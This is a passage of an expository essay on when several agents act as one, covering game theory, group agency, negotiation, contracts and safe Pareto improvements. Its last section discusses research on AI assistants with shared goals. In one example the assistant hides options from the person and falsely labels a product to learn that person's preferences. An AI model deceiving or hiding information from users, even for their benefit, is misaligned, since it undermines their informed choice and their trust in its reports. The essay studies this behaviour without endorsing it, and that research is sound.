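We can try this on the Prisoner's Dilemma by modelling the two agents as one system that maximises the sum of their payoffs. The model predicts that both agents cooperate, but two self-interested agents defect, so it fails before we change anything. Now suppose someone outside the pair deducts 3 from the payoff of any agent who defects. Against a cooperator, defecting now gives 5 − 3 = 2, while cooperating gives 3. Against a defector, defecting gives 1 − 3 = −2, while cooperating gives 0. Both agents now cooperate, as the model predicts.

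| Charge for defecting | Two self-interested agents | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| 1.5 | One defects, the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 3 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

With a charge of 1.5 for defecting, an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 against 3) but by cooperating with a defector (0 against −0.5), so the two agents act differently unless they randomise. The joint system predicts the pair's behaviour correctly only when the charge is above 2, which is what each agent would gain, before the charge, by defecting from mutual cooperation.

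This pair's cooperation depends on the incentives as much as on the agents. Someone who watched them cooperate a thousand times while the charge was 3 could conclude that they were a team. That conclusion would fit all the evidence but fail once the charge was dropped.

It also depends on the objective we give the single agent. The potential function from the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for one defector and 3 for two. A charge on defection reduces the function by the amount of the charge for each defector, so the values become 0, 0.5 and 0 with a charge of 1.5, and 0, −1 and −3 with a charge of 3. A single agent that maximised this function would defect with both bodies when there is no charge, with one when the charge is 1.5, and with neither when it is 3. These choices match those of the separate agents in every row of the table, if we set aside equilibria in which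 the agents randomise.

So this pair behaves like a single agent across the whole range of charges, but when there is no charge, that agent prefers the outcome that both members like less. A modeller who reports that a pair passed the test should therefore say which objective the pair passed with.

### Why a shared payoff is not enough

Two agents who share a payoff can fail the test too. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an example using the payoffs of Hi-Lo. Separate agents who each respond optimally to the other can settle on Low, which a single agent would never choose, so the two models have different sets of stable outcomes.

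The pair passes the test if each agent expects the other to see its choice and respond as well as possible, much as in strong Stackelberg reasoning. Each agent then compares 2 for High with 1 for Low, and both choose High. Whether two agents behave like a single agent therefore depends on how they reason as well as on what they want. Even this reasoning works only when there is a single best joint action, which the two radio devices don't have in a busy hour.

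### An actor and a critic

Jørgensen and colleagues' clearest positive case is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's only goal is to get a high prediction, so it picks the action with the highest one. Neither has the goal of getting the reward itself.

Suppose that action A leads to a sunny spot 20% of the time and action B does so 70% of the time. Otherwise the system ends up in the shade. It receives a reward 90% of the time in the sun and 10% of the time in the shade. An accurate critic predicts

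- for A: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%
- for B: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%

so the actor picks B. If we swap the rewards, so that shade pays off 90% of the time and sun 10%, the predictions become 74% for A and 34% for B, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that cared only about the reward would make both of these choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree whatever the probabilities are.

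The system as a whole acts as if it has a reason to influence whether it ends up in the sun, but a standard way of reading incentives off its diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested drawing it as a single agent, but didn't explain what justified this. The redrawing is justified because the single-agent model still gives the right answers when we change how the world works.

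The proof assumes that the critic is always accurate. If the critic kept its old predictions after we swapped the rewards, the actor would keep choosing B and collect a reward 34% of the time instead of 74%, and the one-agent model would be wrong. A real system needs time to learn, so it may pass the test only once it has settled. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe the settled result and leave out the learning, during which agents can cycle without ever settling.

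### Five countries and a thousand citizens

An exact match is a demanding standard for people, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes to meeting it. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, with diminishing returns, and all suffer from the world total. The detailed model computes an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent, with a payoff of the same form as a citizen's.

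Each intervention, such as a tax or an advertising campaign, changed the incentives by making some citizens value pollution less. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in all the citizens' preferences into a change in each country's preferences, then tested it on 500 new ones. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any intervention.

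They tried three voting rules. Under VCG, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff. Median voting picks the middle vote. Under the last rule, each country draws one citizen at random to act as dictator.

| | VCG | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
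| Average error, countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Average error, baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error removed by the one-agent models | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

A country under VCG is certain to pass the test, because the sum of its citizens' payoffs has exactly the form that the simple model assumes. The error of 0.062 therefore only measures how well the network learned the translation.

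Median voting has no such guarantee, so its small error is more interesting. Suppose three citizens want pollution levels of 2, 5 and 8, and ignore the other countries. The median is 5. If the citizens' payoffs fall equally fast on either side of their preferred levels, VCG picks the average, which is also 5. A tax that lowers the highest preferred level from 8 to 6 moves the average to 4.33 but leaves the median at 5. A country that votes by median can still look like one agent, but the translation has to account for whose preferences have changed.

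The random dictator did worse than the baseline, but I don't think this shows that such a country behaves erratically. After each draw, it behaves exactly like one agent, whoever was drawn, but the network's input included only the interventions, which didn't identify that agent. The country has no single set of preferences that lasts from one draw to the next.

The interventions were also all of one kind and fairly small, so we can't tell from the results whether a country would still look like one agent if its citizens began to care more about the world total, or if half of them emigrated. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism.

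### Shared intentions and commitments

The test looks only at behaviour, so many philosophers of action would say it misses the point. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) discusses small groups with nobody in charge, such as two people singing a duet, but not an orchestra with a conductor. He requires the participants to have plans that fit together and also to respond to each other, as when one singer slows down because the other has run short of breath. As *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* puts it, a shared intention has to lead to the joint activity through "public mutual responsiveness".

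The two agents who face a charge of 3 pass the behavioural test but fail Bratman's. Each cooperates because the charge makes defecting worse for it than cooperating. Neither intends that they cooperate together, and each would do the same whatever the other did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case that John Searle used against an earlier theory of joint intention. In his example, every graduate of a business school believes in Adam Smith's invisible hand and sets out to help humanity by pursuing a private fortune. They all intend to do their part, but it would be odd to say that they are acting together.

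People can also fail in the opposite way, by sharing an intention but not acting as a single agent would. Two friends moving a piano may share the intention to move it and still get it stuck on the stairs, where a single mover with four hands would have turned it round first.

Margaret Gilbert treats *joint commitment* as the defining feature of acting together. A joint commitment begins when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and nobody can change it or withdraw without the others' agreement. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert argues that a shared intention is not made up of matching personal ones, partly because such an account has trouble explaining the parties' obligations to each other. Some philosophers think the ban on withdrawing without agreement is too strict. Abraham Roth suggests a weaker rule, under which one person may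 revise the plan when circumstances change and the other should go along with it unless the first seems to have made a mistake.

Intentions and commitments matter even if we only want good predictions, because they affect what the agents do when the incentives change. If we remove the charge, two agents who cooperated only to avoid it will defect, but two who had committed themselves to each other may keep cooperating, or at least ask to be released first. When we can't run this experiment, finding out why the agents cooperate is often the best substitute.

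Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, sets a weaker condition for group agency than Bratman or Gilbert. On this account, a group acts as one when its members successfully help each other towards a result, even if they are not collectively aware of that result as their goal. One agent successfully helps another if the other is trying to bring something about and the helper ensures that, if the other tries, it happens. A pair can therefore act as one in exactly three ways: the first agent helps the second, the second helps the first, or each helps the other. For example, if Lucy holds the football in place while Charlie Brown kicks it, her help is enough for the pair to act as one.

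This definition allows for cases in which neither agent brings about the result alone but the pair does. That is useful for assigning responsibility, which is Troquard's main concern, and the examples include criminal gangs. We can't use the definition to predict whether the pair would still act together under different incentives, because it describes a single moment of action.

### Judgements that belong to the group

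Christian List and Philip Pettit set a standard closer to the behavioural test. They count a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process these states and act on them. Its members need not share beliefs or desires. Pettit illustrates agency in general with a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. The robot has to detect each bottle's size, distance and direction, and adjust its movements to stand the bottle up.

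A group that meets this standard can differ from its members in surprising ways. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges deciding whether an appellant should get a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the evidence inadmissible? | Yes | No | No | No |
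| Was the confession forced? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Should there be a retrial? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the court votes on the conclusion, it orders a retrial. If it votes on the two grounds and applies the law to the results, it rejects both grounds and refuses one. The same judges with the same opinions can therefore reach either decision, depending on the court's procedure. List and Pettit conclude that we have to treat some groups as agents in their own right, because we can't work out what the group will think from its members' opinions alone.

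The problem also arises with two judges. Suppose A and B sit without C and accept a claim only when both believe it. They agree that there should be a retrial, but not on any ground for one. A modeller who keeps only what the two have in common would describe a court that wants a retrial for no reason, and couldn't predict that the agreement would end if new evidence showed that the confession was voluntary, because B would then change sides.

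Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the formal conditions behind List and Pettit's argument do not naturally describe how groups form judgements. The table leaves out the discussion that real judges have before they vote. If A persuades B that the evidence was inadmissible, most of the court accepts that ground, and both procedures then lead to a retrial. If two agents can talk things over, a puzzling group judgement may only be temporary.

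### Agents made of agents

All of these tests ask whether the pair is one agent. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, thinks that the more important cases are those in which it is useful to see agents at both levels, as with a company and its departments. Kulveit decides whether a collective is an agent much as Jørgensen and colleagues do, by asking whether it helps to model it as one. But he argues that a good mathematical theory of such systems is missing, and that it would have to meet three requirements:

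- The whole and its parts are the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- The theory is rich enough for real situations, including conflict between the levels and cases in which the whole gains power at its members' expense.
- It represents goals and beliefs, and not only actions.

Jørgensen and colleagues' models arguably satisfy the first and third requirements, since a country and a citizen both have goals and respond to incentives. They do less well on the second, because a country's payoff sums up the outcome of its citizens' quarrels, and the quarrels appear only in the detailed model. A model of a company alone cannot represent the company's goals about its own members, such as wanting its employees to be more loyal.

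In a review of Kulveit's proposal, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy was not entirely convinced that hierarchy is the right frame, but agreed that someone should work out when several agents count as one. In Kosoy's toy answer, a choice shows intent if it is the *only* best choice for some combination of beliefs and payoffs. Without the word "only", every choice would qualify, because a constant payoff makes all choices equally good.

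Suppose that two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each may have intended this, since an agent who thinks the other can predict and exploit a definite choice has good reason to toss. But no single agent who controlled both of them could have intended it in Kosoy's sense. The two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so their value is the average of the four payoffs. The single agent could always do at least as well by picking the result with the highest payoff.

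Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a similar theory and calls his version *coalitional agency*. He objects to Harsanyi's weighted sums because nothing protects two agents' separate interests once they have merged this way. Whichever agent turns out to get less has a reason to leave, and each has a reason to lie about what it wants, because the sum depends on what they report. Ngo would instead have the agents bargain over a procedure that each does best by following, such as "I cut the cake, you choose". They could also apply such a procedure to situations they had not foreseen. In Ngo's sketch, the members of a larger agent bet against each other on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on what to value.

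Critics have replied that a good merger leaves no gains unclaimed, and that every such merger produces an ordinary maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. Ngo answers that this works only in idealised bargaining, where nobody lies or backs out. Another objection is that competition turns the members of a close coalition into mere parts. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony, but it hunts so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish, and a simple chess program plans well with no inner members. Ngo accepts that a perfect planner might look like a single maximiser, but expects realistic agents, even ones far more capable than people, to fall well short of that.

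Much of this dispute is about what happens inside one mind. When the members are two people who can leave, Ngo's worry seems stronger to me, as Bob's position after the red cake showed.

Ngo has since helped put part of the idea into mathematics. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes an agent by the probability it would give each outcome if it could control what happened. The agent's payoff from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, which mirrors how engineers train language models. To merge two agents with equal weights, we multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

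Suppose that two agents have the same favourite outcome but different second choices:

| | Shared favourite | Agent 1's second choice | Agent 2's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Agent 2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Merged agent | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Each agent's expected payoff rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Each does better than if it had got its own way, because their disagreement about the lesser outcomes leaves more probability for the one they agree on. Averaging their probabilities would have lowered both payoffs to −0.417.

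Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never help one member without hurting another. Their own method can't either if there are only two possible outcomes. For example, if one agent gives an outcome 80% and the other gives it 60%, the merged agent gives it about 71%, which leaves the first agent worse off. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, but not always. If both agents in the table gave the shared favourite only 50%, and one split the rest 45% to 5% while the other split it 5% to 45%, merging with equal weights would leave both worse off.

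This standard is demanding because it compares the merged agent with a world in which each member gets its own way completely. Two real agents who stay separate usually have to put up with each other's choices, so many pairs that fail the standard would still gain by merging.

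## Checking whether each agent would keep to the joint plan

A joint plan can give the pair the highest possible total payoff and still fail, because one agent does better by refusing it or leaving it halfway. To find out whether this will happen, we have to consider the agents' conflicting goals again and make two checks. The participation check compares what each agent gets from the plan with what it would get without it. The deviation check measures the deviation gain, which is what an agent would gain by leaving the plan while the other keeps to it.

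### Would each agent join?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, work through the participation check with robots that move blocks between numbered slots on a table. Picking up a block costs 1, and so does putting one down. A robot gets nothing for a partly achieved goal. In these examples, a white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2:

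| Encounter | Robot 1's goal | Robot 2's goal | Cost alone | Cost together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 each | 2 each |
| Compromise | White in slot 2, on top of any block | Black in slot 1, on top of any block | 2 each | 6 for one, 2 for the other |
| Conflict | White on top of black in slot 2 | Black on top of white in slot 1 | 2 each | Impossible |

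In the cooperative case, a robot working alone has to move the other block out of the way first, while two robots can each lift a block and swap them. In the compromise case, a robot working alone would put its block on top of the other one. To satisfy both goals, the robots must first fetch two grey blocks to use as bases, which brings the total cost to 8, and each robot would prefer to work alone. In mixed cases, only one robot benefits from the other's presence.

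A robot that can't get rid of the other gains little from knowing what its goal would cost alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore also compare the plan with each goal's *worth*, the most that a robot would pay to achieve it. The robots can agree on a plan that achieves both goals if

- the two jobs together cost no more than the two worths added together, and
- the lighter job costs no more than the smaller worth.

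Suppose the goals in the compromise case are worth 3 to robot 1 and 6 to robot 2. Both conditions hold, and the robots can draw lots so that robot 1 gets the lighter job 7/8 of the time. Their average costs are then 2.5 and 5.5, so each gains 0.5 on average. If the goals were worth 1 and 20 instead, the joint plan would offer a much larger total gain, but robot 1 would refuse even the lighter job, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that robot 2 cannot pay robot 1 to accept it.

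Robots whose goals conflict can still do part of the work together. Suppose both want to reverse a stack of two blocks but disagree about where a third block should go. Each goal is worth 8 and would cost 10 alone, so neither robot would bother. Together they can reverse the stack for 2 each, then toss a coin to decide who spends another 2 on placing the third block. Each expects

0.5 × (8 − 2) − 2 = 1.

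An analyst who kept only the shared goal would tell the robots to reverse the stack and stop. The robots would then each lose 2 and achieve neither goal.

Robots may prefer such a gamble even when both could achieve their goals. In another example, each goal is worth 26, and achieving both costs each robot 24 on average, for a net gain of 2. Suppose they instead do only the shared part, which costs each robot 4, and toss a coin to decide which of them completes its goal, at a further cost of 10 to the winner. Each robot's expected gain is then 0.5 × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4, twice the gain from achieving both goals.

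### Would either agent leave?

An agent's payoff is the team component plus its own conflict component, so

deviation gain = change in the team component + change in the deviator's conflict component.

| Joint plan | Deviation | Change in team component | Change in deviator's conflict component | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo, both High | Either switches to Low | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt, both Stag | Either switches to Hare | −2.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
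| Battle of the Sexes, both at row's favourite film | Column goes to the other film | −2.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both Cooperate | Either defects | −0.5 | +2.5 | +2 |
| Hot-dog vendors, first at the beach and second at the airport | Second moves to the beach | −140 | +160 | +20 |

Both agents would keep to the first three plans, but not to the last two. The Stag Hunt contains some conflict, since a hunter who leaves ends up 3 ahead of the other. But both hunters would stay, because leaving reduces the shared value by more than the hunter gains from the conflict.

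When a plan has the highest team component, no deviation can raise that component, so only the conflict can give an agent a reason to leave. Dropping the conflict is therefore safe if no agent would gain by leaving once it is added back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, subtracting 3 from 5 gives the +2 gain from leaving more directly, but the breakdown also shows how much dropping the conflict matters. Rescaling one agent's payoffs changes the breakdown but not the sign of the total, so this check doesn't need a common unit.

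When a plan has several steps, we have to repeat the check at every point where an agent could leave. Before the robots in the compromise case draw lots, robot 1 expects a net gain of 0.5. But one time in eight it draws the heavier job, which takes 6 units of work for a goal worth 3, a net loss of 3. If it can then leave and get 0, its deviation gain is +3. The plan therefore passes the participation check but fails the deviation check, unless something binds robot 1 to the result of the draw.

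### When the other agent may not keep to the plan

The deviation check assumes that the other agent keeps to the joint plan. A hunter who isn't sure of this has to average over the other hunter's two choices. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, switching from Stag to Hare changes the team component by 1.5 − 4p on average. The switch also raises the deviator's conflict component by 1.5, whatever the other hunter does.

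| Chance that the other hunts stag | Change in team component | Change in deviator's conflict component | Gain from switching to Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −2.5 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 90% | −2.1 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| 60% | −0.9 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.8 |

The team component alone implies that a hunter should stay whenever p is above 37.5%, but including the conflict raises that threshold to 75%. When p is between the two, an analyst who has dropped the conflict will wrongly predict that the hunter stays.

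The rule for ignoring the conflict therefore has to hold for any beliefs the agents might reasonably have about each other, not just when they are certain. Two hunters who each think the other is 70% reliable will both go for hares, even though both prefer the stag and would hunt it if they were sure of each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, doubt makes no difference, because each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does.

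### Hidden goals and false reports

Both checks use the agents' goals and payoffs, which the analyst often learns from the agents themselves. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show how an agent can exploit this. In their example, robot 1 wants the black block on a grey block in slot 2, and robot 2 wants the white block on a grey block in slot 1. Each goal would take a robot 8 units of work alone, and we can value each goal at 8. Together the robots can achieve both goals with one job of 6 units and one of 2. If they toss a coin for the jobs, each does 4 units of work on average and gains 4.

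Suppose robot 1 claims it would be happy with the black block on any block in slot 2. Achieving that goal alone would cost it only 2, so it appears to have no reason to accept more than the lighter job, and robot 2 takes the heavier one. Robot 1 ends up 6 ahead and robot 2 only 2 ahead. Robot 1 also gets the grey block it secretly wanted, because the only arrangement that satisfies both robot 2's goal and the false one has a grey block there.

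This plan passes both checks because neither robot appears to lose by joining, and neither would gain by leaving. The checks can show that a plan is stable given what the agents have reported, but not whether one agent has tricked the other into doing most of the work.

Lying about worth can also lead the robots to reject a good plan. In the compromise case, where the goals are worth 3 and 6, robot 2 could say that its goal is worth only 5.4. The robots would split the smaller apparent surplus equally, and robot 2 would actually gain 0.8 instead of 0.5. But if robot 1 also understates its worth by 0.6, the reported worths add up to 7.8, less than the cost of 8, and the robots reject a plan that would have helped them both.

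A hidden goal can also make an unstable plan pass the deviation check. Under the reported payoffs, a hunter who leaves the stag hunt loses 1. But a hunter who has secretly promised someone a hare, and values keeping the promise at 1.5, gains 0.5 by leaving. The reported loss is a safety margin, because the stag plan stays stable as long as any hidden benefit from leaving is worth less than 1.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein found a negotiation procedure in which agents do best by being honest when only the worths are private, but they could not find one for private goals. The hot-dog vendors could both check the weather afterwards, but someone's enjoyment of a work of art may stay private forever. Kalai and Kalai cite a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that the best joint outcome may be impossible to guarantee when there is private information that nobody else can check.

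### Binding agreements

If a plan fails the deviation check, the agents can bind themselves to it in advance. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a known solution for two players who send representatives to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player tells its representative to cooperate if the other representative has identical instructions, and to defect otherwise. A player who changes the instructions loses the other's cooperation, so neither has a reason to change them. This works only if each side can read the other's instructions and the representatives cannot disobey.

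A mediator can also get both agents to keep to the joint plan. It announces that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both hand their decisions to it, and defect on behalf of an agent if only that agent does. Handing over the decision is then safe, but the agents need to trust the mediator to do what it announced.

An agreement about actions gets harder to write as the plan gets longer. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that the agents may have to specify what each must do in every possible state, and may have to pay for each new contract. Such an agreement also won't help if the plan fails the participation check. In the video game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, but cleaning earns no reward. The best joint plan has one agent clean while the other eats, and no self-interested agent would agree to be the cleaner.

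### Side payments

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, solve the cleaner's problem with contracts that transfer rewards between the agents without restricting their actions. The eater offers a payment for each square of river the cleaner cleans. Both gain, since the apples are worth more than the payments. The eater has to commit to the payments in advance, because if it could choose afterwards whether to give a reward, it would have no reason to do so, and the cleaner would not start.

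In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector must pay 1.5 to a cooperator. In the version used here, the conflict component is 2.5 for a lone defector and −2.5 for a lone cooperator, so the corresponding payment is 2.5. Both agents then get 2.5, and the conflict disappears. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 0.5 less than cooperating would, which equals the change in the team component. Any payment above 2 would make both agents cooperate, much like the outside charge on defection in the previous section, but here the money stays within the pair.

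Kalai and Kalai's Sacrifice game works the same way. The first player can decline, which leaves both players with $0, or give up $1 so that the second gets $3. If the second player pays the first $2 for the sacrifice, both end up with $1, and the first no longer gains by declining.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if everyone can see the full state of the game and the available contracts are varied enough, self-interested agents will always end up with the best total. This also requires transferable rewards and a way to tell who broke the plan. The split of that total can still be unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who proposes the contract could demand 2 in return for signing it. The other would get 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without a contract, while the proposer would get 5.

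### Playing again

If the agents expect to meet again, they may not need a contract. Suppose each cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma until the other defects, then defects forever. An agent who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if the agents expect at least one more round on average, which means the chance of continuing after each round must be at least 50%.

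Repeated interaction can keep agents to the joint plan only if each sees what the other did and neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, they would defect in the last round, so they would have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first. If partners change between rounds, each agent also needs a reliable record of how its new partner has treated others.

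*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these repairs using six language models and four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but individuals are tempted to defect. Without any repair, the models defected throughout. Contracts and mediators worked best, and repeated play produced far less cooperation when partners varied. The repairs worked even better in simulated populations where higher-scoring models became more common. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs, so these results don't depend on the models being kind to each other.

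### Putting the group goal first

Someone who designs both agents can build them to put the shared goal first. Wray, Kumar and Zilberstein (2018), in *Integrated cooperation and competition in multi-agent decision-making*, first compute the best joint policy for the shared goal. They then let each agent pursue its private goal, as long as the group's expected reward stays within a set margin, called *slack*, of the best possible.

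We can try this on the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the average payoff as the group goal. Its highest value is 3.

| Slack | Lowest average allowed | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Whoever chooses first defects, the other cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Both defect | 1, 1 |

With a slack of 0.5, the first agent uses up all the slack by defecting. The second would also like to defect, but that would lower the average to 1, so it has to keep cooperating while the first exploits it. A small slack can therefore be worse for one agent than either no slack or a large one.

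Wray and colleagues had two robots move around a grid of four cells. The group goal was to stay close together, and each robot also had its own box to push. In one version, the rewards for pushing followed a Prisoner's Dilemma. With no slack, the robots met and left the boxes alone. With a slack of 25, which was very generous because the group reward could never be worth more than 40, both pushed their boxes and both got lower private rewards than with no slack. In a second version, based on the Battle of the Sexes, private rewards rose with the slack. In both versions, one robot could always exploit the other, and which one did so depended mainly on the order in which the program optimised them. Wray and colleagues leave the fair division of slack to future work.

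The method needs a designer who can impose the margin, since a self-interested agent would ignore it. It is also slow. Finding a solution for the four-cell grid took about three hours with the largest controllers Wray and colleagues tested.

In *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019), an agent puts its own goal first unless others would find the result unacceptable or both agents would do better by compromising. For example, when two vehicles reach a bottleneck, the slower one lets the faster one through because the faster one would otherwise wait longer. This relies on each vehicle knowing the other's payoffs, so a driver who exaggerates how bad waiting would be could always go first.

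### Making the conflict less damaging

All these repairs try to get the agents to follow a particular joint plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead suggest leaving the conflict unresolved and changing how the agents fight it. They propose a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that leaves no player worse off than in the original game, however that game would have turned out.

In one example, two countries want the same desert. Each sends a representative, with or without an army, and the representative can either demand the desert or give way. An army always gives its country an advantage, so both would normally send one.

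| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second gives way | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First gives way, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Simply banning armies would not be safe. Both representatives would then demand the desert, since doing so would no longer risk a war, and each country would get 1. A country that would have won the desert and got 2 without the ban would be worse off.

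The countries therefore ban armies and tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each side. The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome stays the same. In this example, the change raises the team component of the worst outcome by 4 and leaves the conflict component unchanged.

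Suppose each representative would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War would then break out 1/16 of the time, and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities to see that the new instructions can't leave them worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs. The instructions must be binding and depend on the other country giving the same ones, because if only one country kept its army, it would get 5 and the other −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements built from promises that the players can verify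 after the game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that first work out what they would have done and then, if the result would be wasteful, switch to a result that is better for both players.

Safe improvements are most useful when agents disagree about what will happen without a deal. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. Both get −9 if they both dare and 3 if they both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each an average of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve without a deal, both expect 5 and refuse the toss, although they can't both be right.

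Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by adding an outside investor. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and agree to settle up as if they had played what they wrote, but they actually choose actions that give them a total of 6. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, so they give the remaining 24 to the investor. The investor pays in advance for the chance of receiving this 24. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, that chance is worth 24/36, or 2/3, and each player gains 1/3 whatever happens. The scheme needs payoffs that the players can transfer and an investor who can't influence what they write.

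In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found safe improvements much more often when the players could pay each other. But a game may have several safe improvements, each better for a different player, so the players still have to bargain over which to use. Payments tended to make that bargaining harder, because they gave the players more ways to divide the gains.

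## Using the method on people and AI systems

An assistance game gives a person and an AI assistant the same payoff, so analysing only their shared goals leaves out no conflict. But there is no conflict only because the designers assumed there would be none. In practice, the assistant may have the wrong payoff, the person may make mistakes, several people may share one assistant, and the assistant may see things the person doesn't.

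### When the payoff is not really shared

The office robot described earlier makes paperclips worth θ each and staples worth 1 − θ each. Suppose it learns that θ is 0.7 and makes 90 paperclips, which it values at 63. The designers forgot that the person can use only 40 paperclips, so the 90 are worth only 40 × 0.7 = 28. Making 50 of each would have been worth 28 + 50 × 0.3 = 43. Watching the person for longer would not fix this, because the robot considers only payoffs in which the ninetieth paperclip is worth as much as the first.

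Now suppose that two people share the robot, and that θ is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Making 50 of each gives both of them 50, while making 90 paperclips gives them 81 and 9. The model has room for only one θ. If the robot averages the preferences it sees, and three-quarters of its demonstrations come from the person who likes paperclips, its estimate will be

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

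and it will make 90 paperclips. The total falls from 100 to 90. Nobody chose how much weight to give each person, so the weight went to whoever used the robot most.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

In the original assistance games, the person and the assistant both see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each see only part of it. They asked whether an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants would ever reduce what the person sees, even when another action would have the same effects without hiding anything. They found three reasons it might.

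An assistant may know something it has no way to tell the person it is helping. In one example, a person has to install one of ten versions of CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics chips. Only some versions are available, and only some of those work with the person's other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can only remove versions from the list. Suppose that six are available and two of them work. Someone picking at random from the six has a one in three chance of success. If the assistant hides the four that don't work, the person is certain to pick one that does.

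An assistant may also hide things to find out what a person wants. Suppose the person is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, one made by AMD and one by Intel, and cares only a little which they get. Later, the assistant will have to choose for them between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips, a choice that matters much more to them. If the assistant falsely labels one of the first two computers as having graphics chips, the person's choice shows whether they want graphics chips. Suppose the weak preference is worth 1 and the strong one 10. The person now gets their preferred brand only half the time, an average loss of 0.5, but the assistant no longer has to guess about graphics chips, an average gain of 5. Most people would call this lying, even though it is for the person's benefit.

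The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual explains which is better and by how much, while a short summary explains only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the person compares an average of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98.2% of the time. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. The expected values are

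- summary: 0.982 × 4 = 3.93
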